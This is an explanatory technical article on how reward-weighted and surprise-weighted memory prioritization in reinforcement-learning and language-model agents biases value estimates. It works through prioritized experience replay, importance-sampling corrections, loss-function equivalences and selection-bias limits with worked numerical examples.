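# How reward-weighted memory prioritization can skew what learning agents retain and recall

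## How learning agents store, replay and recall experience

A learning agent here is a program that acts, observes the results and adjusts its later behaviour. It has limited space to store experiences and limited time to revisit them, so its designers have to decide which ones to prioritize. Some use reward-weighted memory prioritization, which is any rule that makes the agent more likely to store, keep, replay or recall experiences that brought it high reward. Others use a salience-weighted rule, which favours experiences that were surprising, extreme or marked important, whether they turned out well or badly. Both kinds of rule can speed up learning, but they can also leave the agent with a wrong estimate of how good its options are or a wrong picture of what its actions lead to.

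### Transitions, value estimates and the temporal-difference error

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal called the reward. At each step, the agent is in a state (such as a board position, or a robot's location and battery level), takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next state. A record of the state, action, reward and next state is called a transition.

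The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run. The return is the total of all the rewards still to come, usually with later ones discounted:

$$\text{return} = r_1 + \gamma\, r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_1$ is the next reward, $r_2$ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ near zero gives little weight to later rewards. The agent can't observe a return in advance, so it uses a value estimate, its prediction of the return from a state or from an action in that state.

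The agent could learn these estimates by playing each episode to the end and averaging the returns, but this is slow, and the returns are noisy because each one depends on many chance events. Temporal-difference (TD) learning instead updates the estimate after every step. It fills in the rest of the return with the agent's current estimate for the next state, which is called bootstrapping. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the target is the observed reward plus γ times the highest value estimate in the next state. The TD error is the target minus the current estimate, and the agent adjusts its estimate by a fraction of that error set by the learning rate.

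The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with three states in a column. Leaving through the exit below the third state gives a reward of 1, all other rewards are 0, γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. In the first episode the agent leaves through the exit by chance, and its estimate for "down" from the third state becomes 1. In the second episode it moves down from the second state to the third and receives no reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the current estimate is 0, so the TD error is 0.9. The example uses a learning rate of 1, so the estimate becomes 0.9 (with a learning rate of 0.1 it would have become 0.09). In the third episode the agent moves down from the first state to the second, and its estimate for that move becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

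An error in the bottom state's value would spread up the column in the same way. Suppose the exit pays only half the time, but the agent keeps replaying the times it paid, so its estimate stays at 1. The correct values for the three states, from the bottom up, would be 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405. The agent would instead have 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the upper two would be wrong even though it had recorded every move from those states correctly.

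### Replay buffers and world models

The simplest agents use each transition for one update and then discard it. This wastes rare experiences and feeds a neural network long runs of near-identical examples, which disrupts training. A replay buffer addresses both problems by storing past transitions, from which the agent draws training examples. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) describes the usual form as a fixed-size queue that drops the oldest transition first and gives every stored transition the same chance of selection. The baseline Atari-playing agents in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (Schaul, Quan and colleagues, 2015) kept the last million transitions and drew 32 at random for each update. They made one update for every four new transitions, so they replayed each transition eight times on average.

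Even a buffer with no built-in preference for reward is an uneven sample of the world, because it holds only what the agent did. Jaeger and Geiger point out that it over-represents states near the starting point early in training and high-reward trajectories later, once the agent has learned to seek them out.

From the same transitions an agent can also learn a world model, a prediction of what happens next, including the reward, after a given action. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the thing to estimate is the distribution $p(s', r \mid s, a)$: the probability of each next state s' and reward r, given the present state s and action a. An equation ties the model to the values:

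$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s',r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma V(s')\,]$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of the action, and V(s') is the value of the state it leads to. An agent with a good model can compute values by planning. Model-free agents, such as those that use plain Q-learning, learn values directly from transitions.

### Memory banks in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a text-generating model that carries out tasks, often by calling software tools. Its built-in knowledge usually stays fixed while it works, and it keeps new experience in a memory bank, an external store of past attempts, lessons or notes that it retrieves into its prompt. *Learning to Remember*, a survey of such systems by Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), lists trajectories, rewards, failures, workflows and skills among the things agents store.

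The designs differ a good deal in how much they process experience before storing it. *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) uses a very simple memory bank, a fixed, read-only collection of complete past attempts, and contrasts it with systems such as Reflexion and ExpeL, which turn attempts into verbal feedback or distilled lessons. A lesson takes less space than a full record and transfers more easily to a new task, but it leaves out the evidence behind it. Han and colleagues warn that an agent can store a workflow as a general skill when it succeeded because of a quirk in one benchmark.

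Replaying a transition changes the network's parameters, and the change remains after the transition has left the buffer. A retrieved note instead affects the agent only while it is in the prompt, though it can come back every time a similar task does. Correcting a bad note may therefore be as easy as deleting it, provided that somebody finds it and the agent has not already written further notes based on it.

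### Where a preference can enter

The first step is admission, in which the agent or its designer decides whether to record an experience at all. Ordinary replay buffers admit everything. Memory banks are much more selective, since some process has to extract, summarise or discard information. Memory-R1, a system in the survey by Han and colleagues, trains a separate memory manager that chooses whether to add, update or delete an entry, or do nothing.

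When its memory is full, an agent must choose which experiences to discard. By default, it removes the oldest, but there are many alternatives. In *Selective Experience Replay for Lifelong Learning* (2018), the agent ranks experiences by importance and removes the lowest-ranked first, while also keeping an ordinary short-term buffer. Retention rules can also aim for even coverage, as in a proposal described in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) that keeps one buffer of recent experience and another spread almost uniformly over states and actions.

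Selection is the choice of what to replay or retrieve from what the store still holds. A replay buffer usually attaches a number, called a priority, to each transition and converts it into a probability of being drawn. A memory bank usually ranks entries by their similarity to the current task, sometimes with other scores added.

The last point is strength, or how much each selected item changes the agent. In reinforcement learning, strength depends on the learning rate, the loss function (the formula that turns an error into a correction) and the importance-sampling weight, which shrinks the update from an over-sampled experience to correct for uneven sampling. In a language-model agent, strength is how much a retrieved passage changes what the model then does, which is harder to measure and set.

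Selection and strength are partly interchangeable. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (2020) proves that uneven sampling with one loss function has the same expected gradient (the same average direction and size of correction) as even sampling with some other loss function. For example, drawing a transition twice as often has the same average effect as doubling its update. Anyone looking for a preference in a reinforcement-learning agent therefore has to inspect both the sampling and the loss function. Weighting cannot make up for a failure to admit or retain an experience, because it only affects experiences in the store. Schaul and colleagues similarly call erasing an experience a more final decision than replaying it less often.

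### Reward, size of reward, surprise and usefulness

Discussions of "important" memories often conflate four properties that can vary separately, including reward and surprise. For example, *Post-learning replay of hippocampal-striatal activity is biased by reward-prediction signals* (Roscow, Howe and colleagues, 2025) describes a rat maze whose three arms delivered sucrose on 75%, 50% and 25% of eligible visits in the first stage of training. If a delivery counts as 1 and a rat has learned the odds, sucrose exceeds its expectation by 0.25 on the 75% arm and by 0.75 on the 25% arm. An unrewarded visit to the 75% arm falls short by 0.75, so it is as surprising as sucrose on the 25% arm, even though it brings no reward. A reward-weighted rule would favour the many successful visits to the 75% arm, while a rule based on surprise would favour rewarded visits to the 25% arm and unrewarded visits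 to the 75% arm.

Prioritizing memories by the size of the reward ignores its sign. A gain of 10 and a loss of 10 are equally large, so this rule keeps large losses as well as large gains, while a reward-weighted rule discards the losses. Size also differs from surprise, since a gain of 10 that the agent fully expected is large but not surprising.

A designer would ideally rank experiences by usefulness, but it is the hardest of the four to observe. Li, Lu and Miao (2021), in *Revisiting Prioritized Experience Replay*, define the value of an experience as the extra cumulative reward that an agent gains from having access to it. They prove that in Q-learning the size of the TD error sets an upper limit on this value. An experience with almost no TD error therefore has little value at that moment, but a very surprising experience can also be useless. For example, a payout that depends on a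 coin flip keeps producing errors even when the agent has nothing more to learn from it. Schaul and colleagues accept that TD error is a poor guide when rewards are noisy.

The neuroscientists Mattar and Daw proposed a more direct measure, which *Exploring replay* (Antonov and Dayan, 2025) explains and extends. Under this measure, the priority of replaying an experience is the product of its gain (how much the update would improve the agent's choice in that state) and its need (roughly, how much the agent can expect to be in that state). A shocking event in a place the agent will never visit again has zero need, and so zero priority. The more useful option to replay can also be the one with the lower expected reward. In Antonov and Dayan's example, an agent knows that one option gives a reward with probability 0.51. Its best guess for another is 0.50, but it is very unsure. Replaying the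 uncertain option has the greater gain once the calculation counts what the agent could learn by trying it.

Standard prioritized replay ranks transitions by surprise. Schaul and colleagues set each transition's priority by the size of its TD error, ignoring the sign, and mention ranking by return only as a possible variant. *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* explains that the sign is ignored because good and bad surprises both show that a value estimate needs improving. So the worry that an agent will remember only its successes does not apply to the standard method, though favoring surprise may cause other problems.

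### From a skewed memory to a wrong estimate

Any of these preferences might have four effects. The store may be skewed, holding experiences in different proportions from those in which they occurred. Recall may be skewed, so that the agent replays or retrieves an unrepresentative sample. The value estimates may be wrong, and so may the world model. Skew in the store or in recall often does not cause errors in the value estimates or the world model.

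When an agent keeps its values in a table with one entry for each state and action, Q-learning reaches the correct values from data of any origin, including old logs from a different system. *Reinforcement Learning* states the conditions: the agent must keep visiting every combination of state and action, and its learning rate must shrink on a suitable schedule. A buffer could hold a thousand transitions from the rewarding end of a maze for every one from the unrewarding end, and the table would still eventually become correct. The guarantee does not cover a buffer that selects by outcome within one state and action, for example by keeping exits that gave a reward and discarding those that did not. It also does not hold for neural networks, where correcting the value of one state changes the values of others.

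Skewed recall can also be harmless. If an agent replays one kind of transition three times as often as another but makes each of those updates a third as large, the average update is the same as under even sampling. Importance-sampling weights at full strength make this adjustment.

For language-model agents, the evidence comes from a related problem, outdated facts. Li and Li (2026), in *What Should an Agent Forget?*, built a system that keeps everything in an archive and selects evidence from it for each question. On 78 questions about updated facts, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 94% correctly with this system. When the system left superseded facts active in the selection, the score fell to 60%, although the archive was the same. The test is small, the same model graded the answers, and outdated facts are a different problem from over-represented successes. Still, the result is fairly direct evidence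 that a store can be full of misleading material without misleading the agent, as long as the agent selects well from it.

Wrong values and a wrong world model can also occur separately. After the second episode in the column of three states, the agent has seen every downward move, and a model built from its records would predict each one correctly. But the agent still estimates the value of moving down from the first state as 0, when the correct value is 0.81. Conversely, a model that confuses two equally valuable next states is wrong about the world but still gives correct values.

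People are a useful comparison because they also remember selectively, and an experimenter can ask them separately what they remember and what they expect. Qasim, Panov and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal-cingulate dynamics in the human brain link reinforcement-learning and memory*, found that better-than-expected outcomes in a gambling task predicted later memory for the images tied to them. People also tend to remember material whose emotional tone matches their current mood, an effect called mood-congruent recall.

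## How selective sampling shifts an estimate

The same action in the same state can lead to different outcomes, and the action's value is the average of those outcomes, weighted by how often each occurs. If an agent replays some outcomes disproportionately often, its estimate of the value shifts toward them.

### The covariance formula

Let Y be the outcome of the action. For a TD learner, Y is the target. Let w be the relative weight the agent gives each outcome when it samples from memory, so that an outcome with w = 2 turns up twice as often, compared with its true frequency, as one with w = 1. The mean of the sampled outcomes is E[wY]/E[w], where E stands for an average at the true frequencies. Since the covariance of w and Y is E[wY] − E[w]E[Y], subtracting the true mean leaves

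$$\frac{E[wY]}{E[w]} - E[Y] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, Y)}{E[w]}$$

If better outcomes tend to have larger weights, the covariance between weight and outcome is positive and the estimate is too high, while the estimate is too low if worse outcomes tend to have larger weights.

Biologists use the same expression for natural selection, with an organism's fitness as the weight and a trait as the outcome. It is one of the two terms of the Price equation, which Frank (2012) derives in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. George Price wrote that the mathematics applied "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general", and *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) extends it to learning algorithms. Critics have called the equation a tautology. Frank agrees that it is an identity, and concedes that in its general form it can't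 follow a population through several rounds of selection. The same limit applies here, because the formula gives the shift for a known set of weights, while an agent that samples by surprise changes its weights whenever it changes its estimate.

The shift is zero in three cases. The first is when the weights are unrelated to the outcomes. An agent that favours recent transitions in an unchanging environment replays a skewed sample but still gets the right average. So does an agent that replays one action far more often than another. *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) points out that prioritized replay determines both how often an agent revisits each state and action and which of the recorded outcomes of that action it revisits. If the agent keeps a separate estimate for each action, only the choice among outcomes can shift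 the average. A neural network that can't tell two states apart pools their outcomes, so favouring one state also shifts their shared estimate.

The shift is also zero when the whole target is constant, since nothing covaries with a constant. A fixed reward followed by a random next state still produces varying targets. Finally, there is no shift if the agent uses importance-sampling weights at full strength.

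### A bet that pays 100 or nothing

Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof test replay methods on a choice between a safe option and a bet. The safe option always gives a reward of 2. The bet gives a reward of 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gives nothing, so its mean reward is 1 and the safe option is better.

Suppose the agent's estimate starts at the correct value of 1, and the agent samples the bet's outcomes in proportion to |error|^0.6, where the error is the gap between the outcome and the current estimate. Schaul and colleagues chose this exponent for this form of prioritized replay after a coarse search on eight Atari games. A win is 99 away from the estimate and a loss is 1 away, so each win has 99^0.6, or about 15.75, times the weight of a loss. Wins are 1% of real outcomes but make up 0.1575/(0.1575 + 0.99), or 13.7%, of the replayed ones, and the mean of the replayed outcomes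 is about 13.7. The covariance formula gives the same result, since dividing the covariance of 14.61 by the average weight of 1.148 gives a shift of 12.7.

The estimate doesn't climb all the way to 13.7, because its own movement changes the weights. As it rises, losses become more surprising and the agent replays them more. To find where it stops, call the estimate q and assume the agent trains with a squared-error loss, under which each replayed outcome moves q in proportion to the error. The total pull of an outcome is then its true frequency, times its sampling weight |error|^0.6, times the error itself. The upward pull from wins balances the downward pull from losses when

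$$0.01\,(100 - q)^{1.6} = 0.99\, q^{1.6}$$

which gives q ≈ 5.4. Wins are 5.4% of replays at this point, more than five times their real frequency. The bet now looks better than the safe option, and an agent that takes whichever option has the higher estimate will give up one unit of reward, on average, every time it chooses. Collecting more data doesn't help, because nothing in the calculation depends on how much data there is.

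### Undoing the skew with weights

The standard remedy is to multiply each update by an importance-sampling weight. Schaul and colleagues use

$$\left(\frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{b}$$

where N is the number of transitions in the buffer, P(i) is the probability of drawing transition i, and b is the strength of the correction, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Most papers write it as β. In the bet, the weight takes away a factor of |error|^(0.6b), so the exponent 1.6 in the balance equation becomes 1 + 0.6(1 − b).

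| Correction strength b | Exponent | Estimate of the bet | Option that looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 5.4 | bet |
| 0.4 | 1.36 | 3.3 | bet |
| 0.7 | 1.18 | just under 2 | safe option, barely |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 | safe option |

The agent starts choosing correctly well before its estimate becomes accurate. At b = 0.7, it still estimates the bet's value at almost twice the true value, but that estimate no longer exceeds the guaranteed reward of 2. Whether a biased estimate leads to a wrong choice depends on how close the options are in value.

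Schaul and colleagues start b at 0.4 and raise it steadily to 1 by the end of training. They suggest that a small bias matters little early on, when the targets are changing anyway. In this example, however, the early bias more than triples the bet's estimated value. If the estimate adjusted fully to each change in b, the agent would prefer the bet for the first half of training.

These figures describe the point where the estimate settles, and they assume that the buffer holds wins and losses in their true proportions and that every priority is up to date. In practice, the agent updates only the priorities of the transitions it has just replayed, and the rest go stale, as Pan, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay*. The figures also use the weights exactly as the formula gives them. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience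 Replay* (2025) gives the usual account, in which b = 1 is a full correction, but most implementations also divide each weight by the largest one in the batch. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof show that this changes the average update. With a batch of one transition, for example, every weight becomes 1, so there is no correction whatever the value of b. Still, the idealised answer seems close in this case. At b = 0.4 it puts the estimate 2.3 too high, and Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof measured a shift of 2.4 when they trained agents on the bet.

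### Uneven sampling as a change of loss function

The exponent in the balance equation arises because sampling unevenly is equivalent to changing the loss function. When an agent samples its memories evenly and minimises squared error, each memory's average pull on the estimate is proportional to its error. Sampling in proportion to |error|^0.6 makes that pull proportional to |error|^1.6, as it would be if the agent sampled evenly and minimised |error|^2.6. The agent in the example is therefore no longer minimising squared error, even though its code specifies that loss.

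*An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* proves the general version. If the loss is |error|^τ, the sampling exponent is α and the correction strength is b, then prioritized replay has the same expected gradient, up to a constant factor, as even sampling with the loss

$$|\text{error}|^{\,\tau + \alpha - \alpha b}$$

The best estimate depends on which power of |error| is minimised. Power 1 gives the median outcome, which is 0 for the bet, and power 2 gives the mean, which is 1. Higher powers weight the largest errors more heavily, which moves the estimate toward rare extremes. A power of 2.6 gives 5.4, and as the power grows without limit, the estimate approaches 50, halfway between the two possible payoffs, however rare the larger one is.

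Pan and colleagues show that sampling in direct proportion to the error turns a squared loss into a cubic one. On the bet, this gives an estimate of 9.1. They also prove that the cubic loss learns faster at first, because it takes larger steps while errors are large. In their example, 1,000 training examples each start with an error of 2, and the cubic loss is quicker to bring the total error down from 2,000 to 570. With equal step sizes, however, the two losses take almost exactly the same time to reach 570, and the squared loss reaches any lower total sooner. The bias and the early speed both come from sampling in proportion to the error, which is one reason to use weak correction at first and full correction later.

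The equivalence also shows how to sample unevenly without bias or importance-sampling weights. The sampling power α and the loss power τ have to add up to 2. For example, the agent can sample in proportion to the error (α = 1) and train on the absolute error (τ = 1), so that every replayed outcome moves the estimate by the same fixed step. With the estimate of the bet at 1, the agent over-samples wins by a factor of 99, but a win moves the estimate no further than a loss does. The upward pull (0.01 × 99) equals the downward pull (0.99 × 1), so the estimate stays at 1. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* proves that this pairing has the least noisy gradient of any that matches the squared loss on average.

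Fixed steps can overshoot when the estimate is already close, so the paper proposes a compromise called Loss-Adjusted Prioritized replay (LAP). LAP uses the Huber loss, which is squared for errors up to 1 and absolute beyond that, and gives all errors below 1 the same priority. A companion method, the Prioritized Approximation Loss (PAL), samples evenly and gets the same average gradient as LAP by changing only the loss.

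Comparing LAP and PAL separates the effect of the sampling from that of the loss. On simulated robot-control tasks, the two methods did about equally well. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, LAP scored about 7,900 and PAL about 8,300, compared with 6,400 for the same algorithm with ordinary replay and 5,600 with standard prioritized replay. The gain there came from the loss, and the uneven sampling contributed little. On ten Atari games, LAP beat standard prioritized replay in nine, with an average improvement of 53%, while PAL did worse than standard prioritized replay in six. The sampling itself therefore seems to help in some environments, perhaps those where rewards are rare or delayed.

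LAP removes the bias toward outliers, but it does not restore the mean. With α = 0.6, its estimate for the bet would settle at about 0.16, far below the true value of 1. This error does no harm when the safe option pays 2, but if the safe option paid 0.5, the agent would wrongly turn down the bet. The paper acknowledges that its target lies between a median and a mean, and argues that this is reasonable because deep reinforcement learning produces many large errors that are only noise. That defence is fair only when the extreme targets are mistakes rather than real payoffs.

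Even without LAP, whether an agent overvalues a long shot depends on the loss as well as the sampling rule. With a Huber loss instead of squared error, and no importance-sampling weights, standard prioritized replay would value the bet at about 0.32, so the same preference for surprising outcomes would lead to an underestimate. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof calculate that the Huber loss with even sampling would give about 0.01.

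### Favouring good outcomes

The covariance between a quantity and anything that increases with it can't be negative, so a reward-weighted rule raises an estimate or, if the outcome doesn't vary, leaves it unchanged. A rule based on surprise can raise or lower the estimate, depending on whether the rare outcomes are high or low.

A common choice is to weight a reward r by exp(r/t), where t is called the temperature. A high temperature makes the weights nearly equal, and a low one concentrates them on the best outcomes. At t = 100, a win on the bet has e ≈ 2.7 times the weight of a loss, and the estimate is 2.7. The estimate rises to 6.9 at t = 50 and to 99.6 at t = 10, which is close to what it would be if the bet always paid. At any temperature below about 142, the agent values the bet above the safe option. Because the weights depend on the reward and not on the agent's estimate, losses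 don't gain weight by becoming more surprising as the estimate rises, so the estimate converges to the weighted mean.

Both kinds of rule overrate the lottery ticket, but they err in opposite directions on a bet that loses 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise loses nothing. The bet's mean is −1. By symmetry with the lottery ticket, sampling by |error|^0.6 gives an estimate of −5.4, which makes the salience-weighted agent too cautious. Reward weighting at t = 100 gives −0.37, so the reward-weighted agent isn't cautious enough.

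For outcomes that follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), exponential weighting has a simple effect. Multiplying the curve by exp(r/t) gives another bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved up by

$$\frac{\text{variance}}{t}$$

The shift grows with the variance, so the rule makes an agent overvalue risky options most. An option with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 is worth less on average than a sure 2, but at t = 9 the shift is 1 and the two look equal. At t = 3 the shift is 3 and the risky option appears to be worth 4. A second option with the same mean but a standard deviation of 1 would appear to be worth only 1.33 at t = 3, so the agent would see a large difference between two equally good options.

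A blunter rule keeps outcomes above some cutoff and discards the rest. Keeping only the better half of normally distributed outcomes raises their mean by 0.80 standard deviations and cuts their spread to 0.60 of its original value, because the lower half is missing. Keeping only the best tenth raises the mean by 1.75 standard deviations and cuts the spread to 0.41 of its original value. An agent that judged its uncertainty by the spread of its memories would be overconfident as well as too optimistic.

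When good and bad outcomes are evenly balanced, salience weighting widens the spread of replayed outcomes without shifting their mean. Suppose the outcomes are normally distributed and the estimate is at the true mean. Outcomes equally far above and below it have the same weight, so the covariance between weight and outcome is zero and the estimate doesn't move, even though the weights depend on the outcomes. But sampling by |error|^α multiplies the variance of the replayed outcomes by 1 + α, so with α = 0.6 the standard deviation rises by about 26%. This doesn't affect an agent that learns only averages, but one that learns the whole range of outcomes, perhaps in order to avoid risk, will overestimate how much they vary. Psychologists have proposed a related rule for people, called utility-weighted sampling, in which extreme outcomes come to mind too often.

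### Why reweighting cannot restore missing outcomes

All of the corrections so far work on outcomes that are still in memory. Even at full strength, importance-sampling weights only bring the agent back to the proportions in its buffer. If the buffer itself is a selected sample, the agent needs a second correction, one that takes account of how likely it was to keep each outcome. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2008), in *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory*, give the exact form:

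$$\text{true probability} = \frac{\Pr(\text{kept})}{\Pr(\text{kept} \mid \text{outcome})} \times \text{probability among kept outcomes}$$

Suppose the agent keeps every win on the bet but only one loss in ten. The average of the outcomes it keeps is 9.2. Counting each kept loss ten times brings the average back to 1.

The correction requires an accurate account of the agent's selection rule, and fairly small mistakes in it cause large errors. If the calculation assumed that the agent had kept one loss in five, it would count each loss only five times and give an estimate of 1.98, nearly double the true value. The correction also requires enough examples of the rarely kept outcomes. An agent that keeps one loss in a thousand has more than a one-in-three chance of keeping none of the roughly 990 losses in 1,000 plays, which would leave no losses to multiply.

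If the agent discards every loss, the formula fails because the probability of keeping a loss is zero, and the weight would be one divided by zero. The memory holds only payoffs of 100, so their weighted average is 100 whatever positive weights the agent uses. No other method could do better from the same memory, because a bet that pays 1% of the time and a bet that pays half the time leave identical records once the losses are gone.

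To recover the mean, the agent needs a count of how often it took the bet and some information about the payoffs it discarded, such as their running average. The count alone is not enough. Cortes and colleagues describe how to estimate weights from such a count when selection doesn't depend on the outcome, but here it does. The agent kept one play in a hundred, so the method would give every surviving record of the bet a weight of 100. Those records are all wins, so the estimate would stay at 100.

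A similar result holds for actions that never appear in a log of past decisions. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study systems such as recommenders that learn from logs by reweighting. They prove that the standard estimator is off by exactly the expected reward of the unlogged actions, because it counts their reward as zero, and that even unlimited data doesn't remove this error. In their example, rewards run from −1 to 0, so zero is the best possible score. A good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one averages −0.7. But if the bad policy chooses unlogged actions 60% of the time and these all have a reward of −1, its estimated average is also −0.1, so the learner may pick either policy.

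Sachdeva and colleagues suggest workarounds such as forbidding the unlogged actions or filling in a guess for their rewards. The first works because the learner can see which actions are missing. An agent that has deleted only its losses can't detect the gap this way, since the bet is still in its memory with a long list of payoffs. It would have to guess the missing rewards from something other than the memories it kept.

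## Replay that favours surprising experiences

Prioritized experience replay is the standard way to make a reinforcement-learning agent replay surprising experiences more often. It gave a wrong estimate for the bet, where there was only one number to learn and the priorities were always up to date. A working agent, however, has many thousands of estimates, mostly outdated priorities, and usually a neural network that links the estimates. Whether the method helps such an agent depends a good deal on the task.

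### How prioritized replay works

Schaul and colleagues motivate the method with an artificial task, the Blind Cliffwalk. The agent moves along a row of n states with a reward only at the end. In each state, one action moves it forward and the other ends the episode. An agent acting at random reaches the reward with probability 1/2ⁿ, or about one time in a thousand for ten states, so its replay buffer fills with redundant failures. An agent that always replayed the transition that would most reduce its overall error learned exponentially faster than one that replayed transitions at random. Real agents can't know in advance which transition that is, so Schaul and colleagues instead use the size of the TD error, which a Q-learning agent already computes.

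When the agent stores a new transition, it gives it the highest priority that any transition has had so far. It doesn't yet know the TD error, and a high priority makes an early replay likely. It then draws transition i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

where the priority p is the size of the last TD error plus a small constant, which keeps every transition in play. With α = 0 the draw is uniform. With α = 0.6, a transition with ten times the error of another comes up about four times as often.

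Schaul and colleagues tried always replaying the transition with the largest error and found several drawbacks. A transition with a small error on its first visit may drop out of the buffer before the agent replays it, and a single noisy reward can lead to many replays. Errors also shrink slowly in a neural network, so the agent keeps replaying a small set of transitions and overfits to them.

The agent scales each update by its importance-sampling weight, with the correction strength b rising to 1 over training. It then replaces the priorities of the transitions it has just replayed with their new TD errors. In the Atari experiments, it replayed 32 transitions at a time from a buffer of a million, so nearly all the priorities dated from earlier versions of the network.

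A second version of the method sets the priority to 1/rank, where the transition with the largest error has rank 1. Schaul and colleagues expected it to be more robust because an outlier can't rank above first, however large its error. It still favours rare outcomes. Suppose a buffer holds 1,000 plays of the bet, ten of them wins, and the agent's estimate is correct. The wins take the top ten ranks. With the exponent of 0.7 that Schaul and colleagues chose for this version, they make up about 17% of replays, compared with 13.7% in the version based on the size of the error.

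### The Atari record

In 2015, Schaul and colleagues added rank-based prioritization to DQN, an agent that plays Atari games, and it beat uniform replay on 41 of 49 games. The median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human player. With Double DQN, a stronger agent, error-based prioritization beat uniform replay on 42 of 57 games and raised the median from 111% to 128%. Prioritized agents matched the performance of the uniform ones in less than half the training time.

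These games were only a mild test of the method's weakness, however. The agents clipped every reward and TD error to the range from −1 to 1, so a reward of 100 counted as 1. Schaul and colleagues suspect that their two versions performed alike because clipping removes outliers. They also describe the environments as nearly deterministic. For noisier ones, they suggest ranking transitions by how much the error has changed since the last replay. An error that comes only from chance would not shrink, so it would get little priority. In preliminary experiments, this ranking did no better than the plain TD error, though they note that this may reflect their choice of environments.

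### A chain of fifty states

Later comparisons gave mixed results. *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization* (Panahi, Patterson and colleagues, 2024) examines why, using a task that should suit prioritization. The agent starts at the left end of a chain of 50 states and moves left or right, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the right end. Information about the reward has to travel back through the whole chain, one bootstrapped update at a time, and uniform replay wastes most of its updates on states which that information hasn't reached.

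They compared the full algorithm with Naive PER, a version that samples in direct proportion to the TD error, without the exponent or importance-sampling weights. In the first experiments the agent moved at random and only had to predict the value of each state. When each state had its own table entry, both versions learned faster than uniform replay. Naive PER first concentrated on the rewarded transition and then worked backward along the chain. At the start of such a task only the reward has surprised the agent, so favouring surprise is much the same as favouring reward.

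The chain is also an easy test because the random agent goes left or right with equal probability from most states, and sampling by surprise does not bias the average of such evenly balanced outcomes.

When a neural network replaced the table, Naive PER's error rose early in training before it fell. The likely cause is a feedback loop. The agent repeatedly replays the final, rewarded transition, which raises the estimate for the last state. Because all states share the network's parameters, the estimates for nearby states rise too. Bootstrapping then uses those estimates as targets for the states before them, which creates new errors, more replay and further overestimation.

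Panahi and colleagues tested this explanation by computing the targets from a target network, an older copy of the network, so that an inflated estimate would not immediately affect the targets. The less often they updated the copy, the smaller the early rise in error. When they updated it every 500 steps, the learned values looked much like those in the table. But the delay also slowed the spread of correct information, so the gain over uniform replay was minor.

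The full algorithm did not show the early rise, probably because of its importance-sampling weights. But its advantage over uniform replay was smaller with a network than with a table. Panahi and colleagues suggest that its safeguards make it behave more like uniform replay.

Faster prediction did not lead to better decisions. When the agent had to choose its own moves in the same chain, tabular Q-learning with uniform replay beat Naive PER and tied with the full algorithm. With neural networks, the differences were too small to separate from chance, even over 50 runs. On four other standard control problems, with 100 runs of each method, no form of prioritization learned faster than uniform replay. Findings from these small tasks don't overturn the Atari results, but the chain was close to a best case for prioritization.

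### Stale priorities and missing states

Prioritized replay may fall short because agents rarely run it as intended, since most of their priorities are out of date. Pan and colleagues tested this by training a network to fit a function that oscillates quickly on one half of its range and slowly on the other. When they recomputed every priority after each update, prioritized sampling directed effort to the harder half, as it should. When they refreshed only the examples just drawn, as agents do in practice, the network learned much more slowly and did worse than with uniform sampling.

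They found a similar gain from fresh priorities in Mountain Car, where the agent has to rock an underpowered car up a hill. They used a very small network, with two layers of 16 units, so that each update would disturb the estimates for many other states. But Panahi and colleagues found that recomputing priorities in the 50-state chain brought no benefit with neural networks, and that recomputing too often made the full algorithm worse. In Mountain Car, with 64 units per layer and priorities recomputed every ten steps, they still found no improvement over uniform replay. Stale priorities therefore seem to matter most when the network is small enough for one update to disturb many estimates, and they can't fully explain the mixed results.

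Poor coverage is harder to fix. When Pan and colleagues cut the training set for the curve to 400 examples, most of the advantage of perfectly updated priorities disappeared. They also plotted the states in a prioritized agent's buffer early in training, in a grid world where the agent had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. The buffer held few states from the top left or the right half of the grid, and no sampling method could supply states the agent had never visited or measure how surprising they were.

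To fix this, they searched for states with large estimated errors, including states the agent had not visited, and had a world model predict what would happen there. This method beat prioritized replay across their benchmarks. It also kept improving when they raised the number of updates per step from 10 to 30, while both kinds of ordinary replay gained little. Prioritized replay sometimes did worse than uniform replay, including on two simulated walking and hopping robots.

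### Which actions the agent revisits, and which outcomes

The bet points to a more specific fault. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof write the two choices that prioritized replay makes in a single draw as separate factors. Let u be a transition's priority raised to the power α, let s be the sum of u over all stored transitions with the same state and action, and let S be the sum over the whole buffer. Then

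$$P(i) = \frac{s}{S} \times \frac{u_i}{s}$$

The first factor affects which state and action are chosen, and the second affects which of the recorded outcomes is chosen. Only the second factor inflated the estimated value of the bet.

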